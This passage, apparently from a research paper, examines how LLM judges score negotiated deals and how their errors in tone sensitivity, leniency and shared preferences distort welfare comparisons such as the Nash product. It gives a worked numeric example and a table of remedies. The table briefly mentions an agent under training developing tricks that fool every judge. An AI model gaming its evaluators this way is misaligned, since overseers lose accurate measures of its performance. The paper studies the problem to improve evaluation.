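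Rankings changed much less. Changing the tone never moved a model's average by more than 0.011 on a standard 0-to-1 measure of the quality of the top ten results. Some passages still changed order, and in the least stable case about 13% of pairs would have changed places, assuming no ties. The rude instructions also discouraged explanation, so tone may not be the only cause of the changes.

To compare welfare, a judge must rank outcomes correctly and also score them at the right level. If a judge becomes equally lenient towards both parties, the gap between their scores stays correct, but a loss can be scored as a gain. Leniency can also change which deal has the higher Nash product, which multiplies the two parties' scores. Suppose deal 1 is worth 20 to one party and 80 to the other, deal 2 is worth 42 to each, and a lenient judge adds 12 points to every score. Deal 2 has the higher product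 on the correct scores (1,764 against 1,600), but deal 1 has the higher product on the lenient scores (2,944 against 2,916).

| | Deal 1 | Deal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True scores | 20 and 80 | 42 and 42 |
| True Nash product | 1,600 | 1,764 |
| Judged scores | 32 and 92 | 54 and 54 |
| Judged Nash product | 2,944 | 2,916 |

The gap error is zero in both deals, but anyone choosing between them by the judge's scores would pick the lopsided one. An audit that checked only the gap, or only whether the judge ranked the parties correctly within each deal, would have passed this judge.

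A judge's severity can also cause an error in the gap between buyers' and sellers' scores if a team uses different instructions for each group. Using the same wording for both avoids this, and trying several wordings shows how much the scores depend on the wording.

### Matching the remedy to the error

| Source of error | Average over a swap | Panel of models | Correction with true values |
|---|---|---|---|
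| Private facts missing from the transcript | No effect | No effect | Corrects the average, not each deal |
| Order or labels | Removes it from the gap | Helps only if the judges' biases differ | Corrects the average |
| A preference that all the judges share | Helps only if the swap exchanges the feature they prefer | No effect | Corrects the average |
| Drift as an agent trains | No effect on new tricks | Misses tricks that fool every judge | Needs new true values for each policy |

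The difference between an average and a single deal matters most when facts are missing. In the bike sale, the same messages could leave the seller $25 ahead or $25 behind. If both happen equally often, a correction can bring the judge's average gap to the correct value of zero, but the judge is still off by $25 in every sale. A mediator handling one dispute would do better to interview the parties privately, as in the domain sales. If the facts are already in the prompt, having the judge calculate payoffs step by step may be enough.

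Training a judge on participants' own ratings could reduce a preference that other judges share, and would adjust individual scores as well as averages. But DeliberationJudge, which was trained on such ratings, was much less accurate on new questions, so a judge like this would need a new audit whenever the subject changed.

Correcting a shared preference also requires true values from payoffs or from the parties themselves. If the labels come from outside raters with the same preference, the correction won't remove it.
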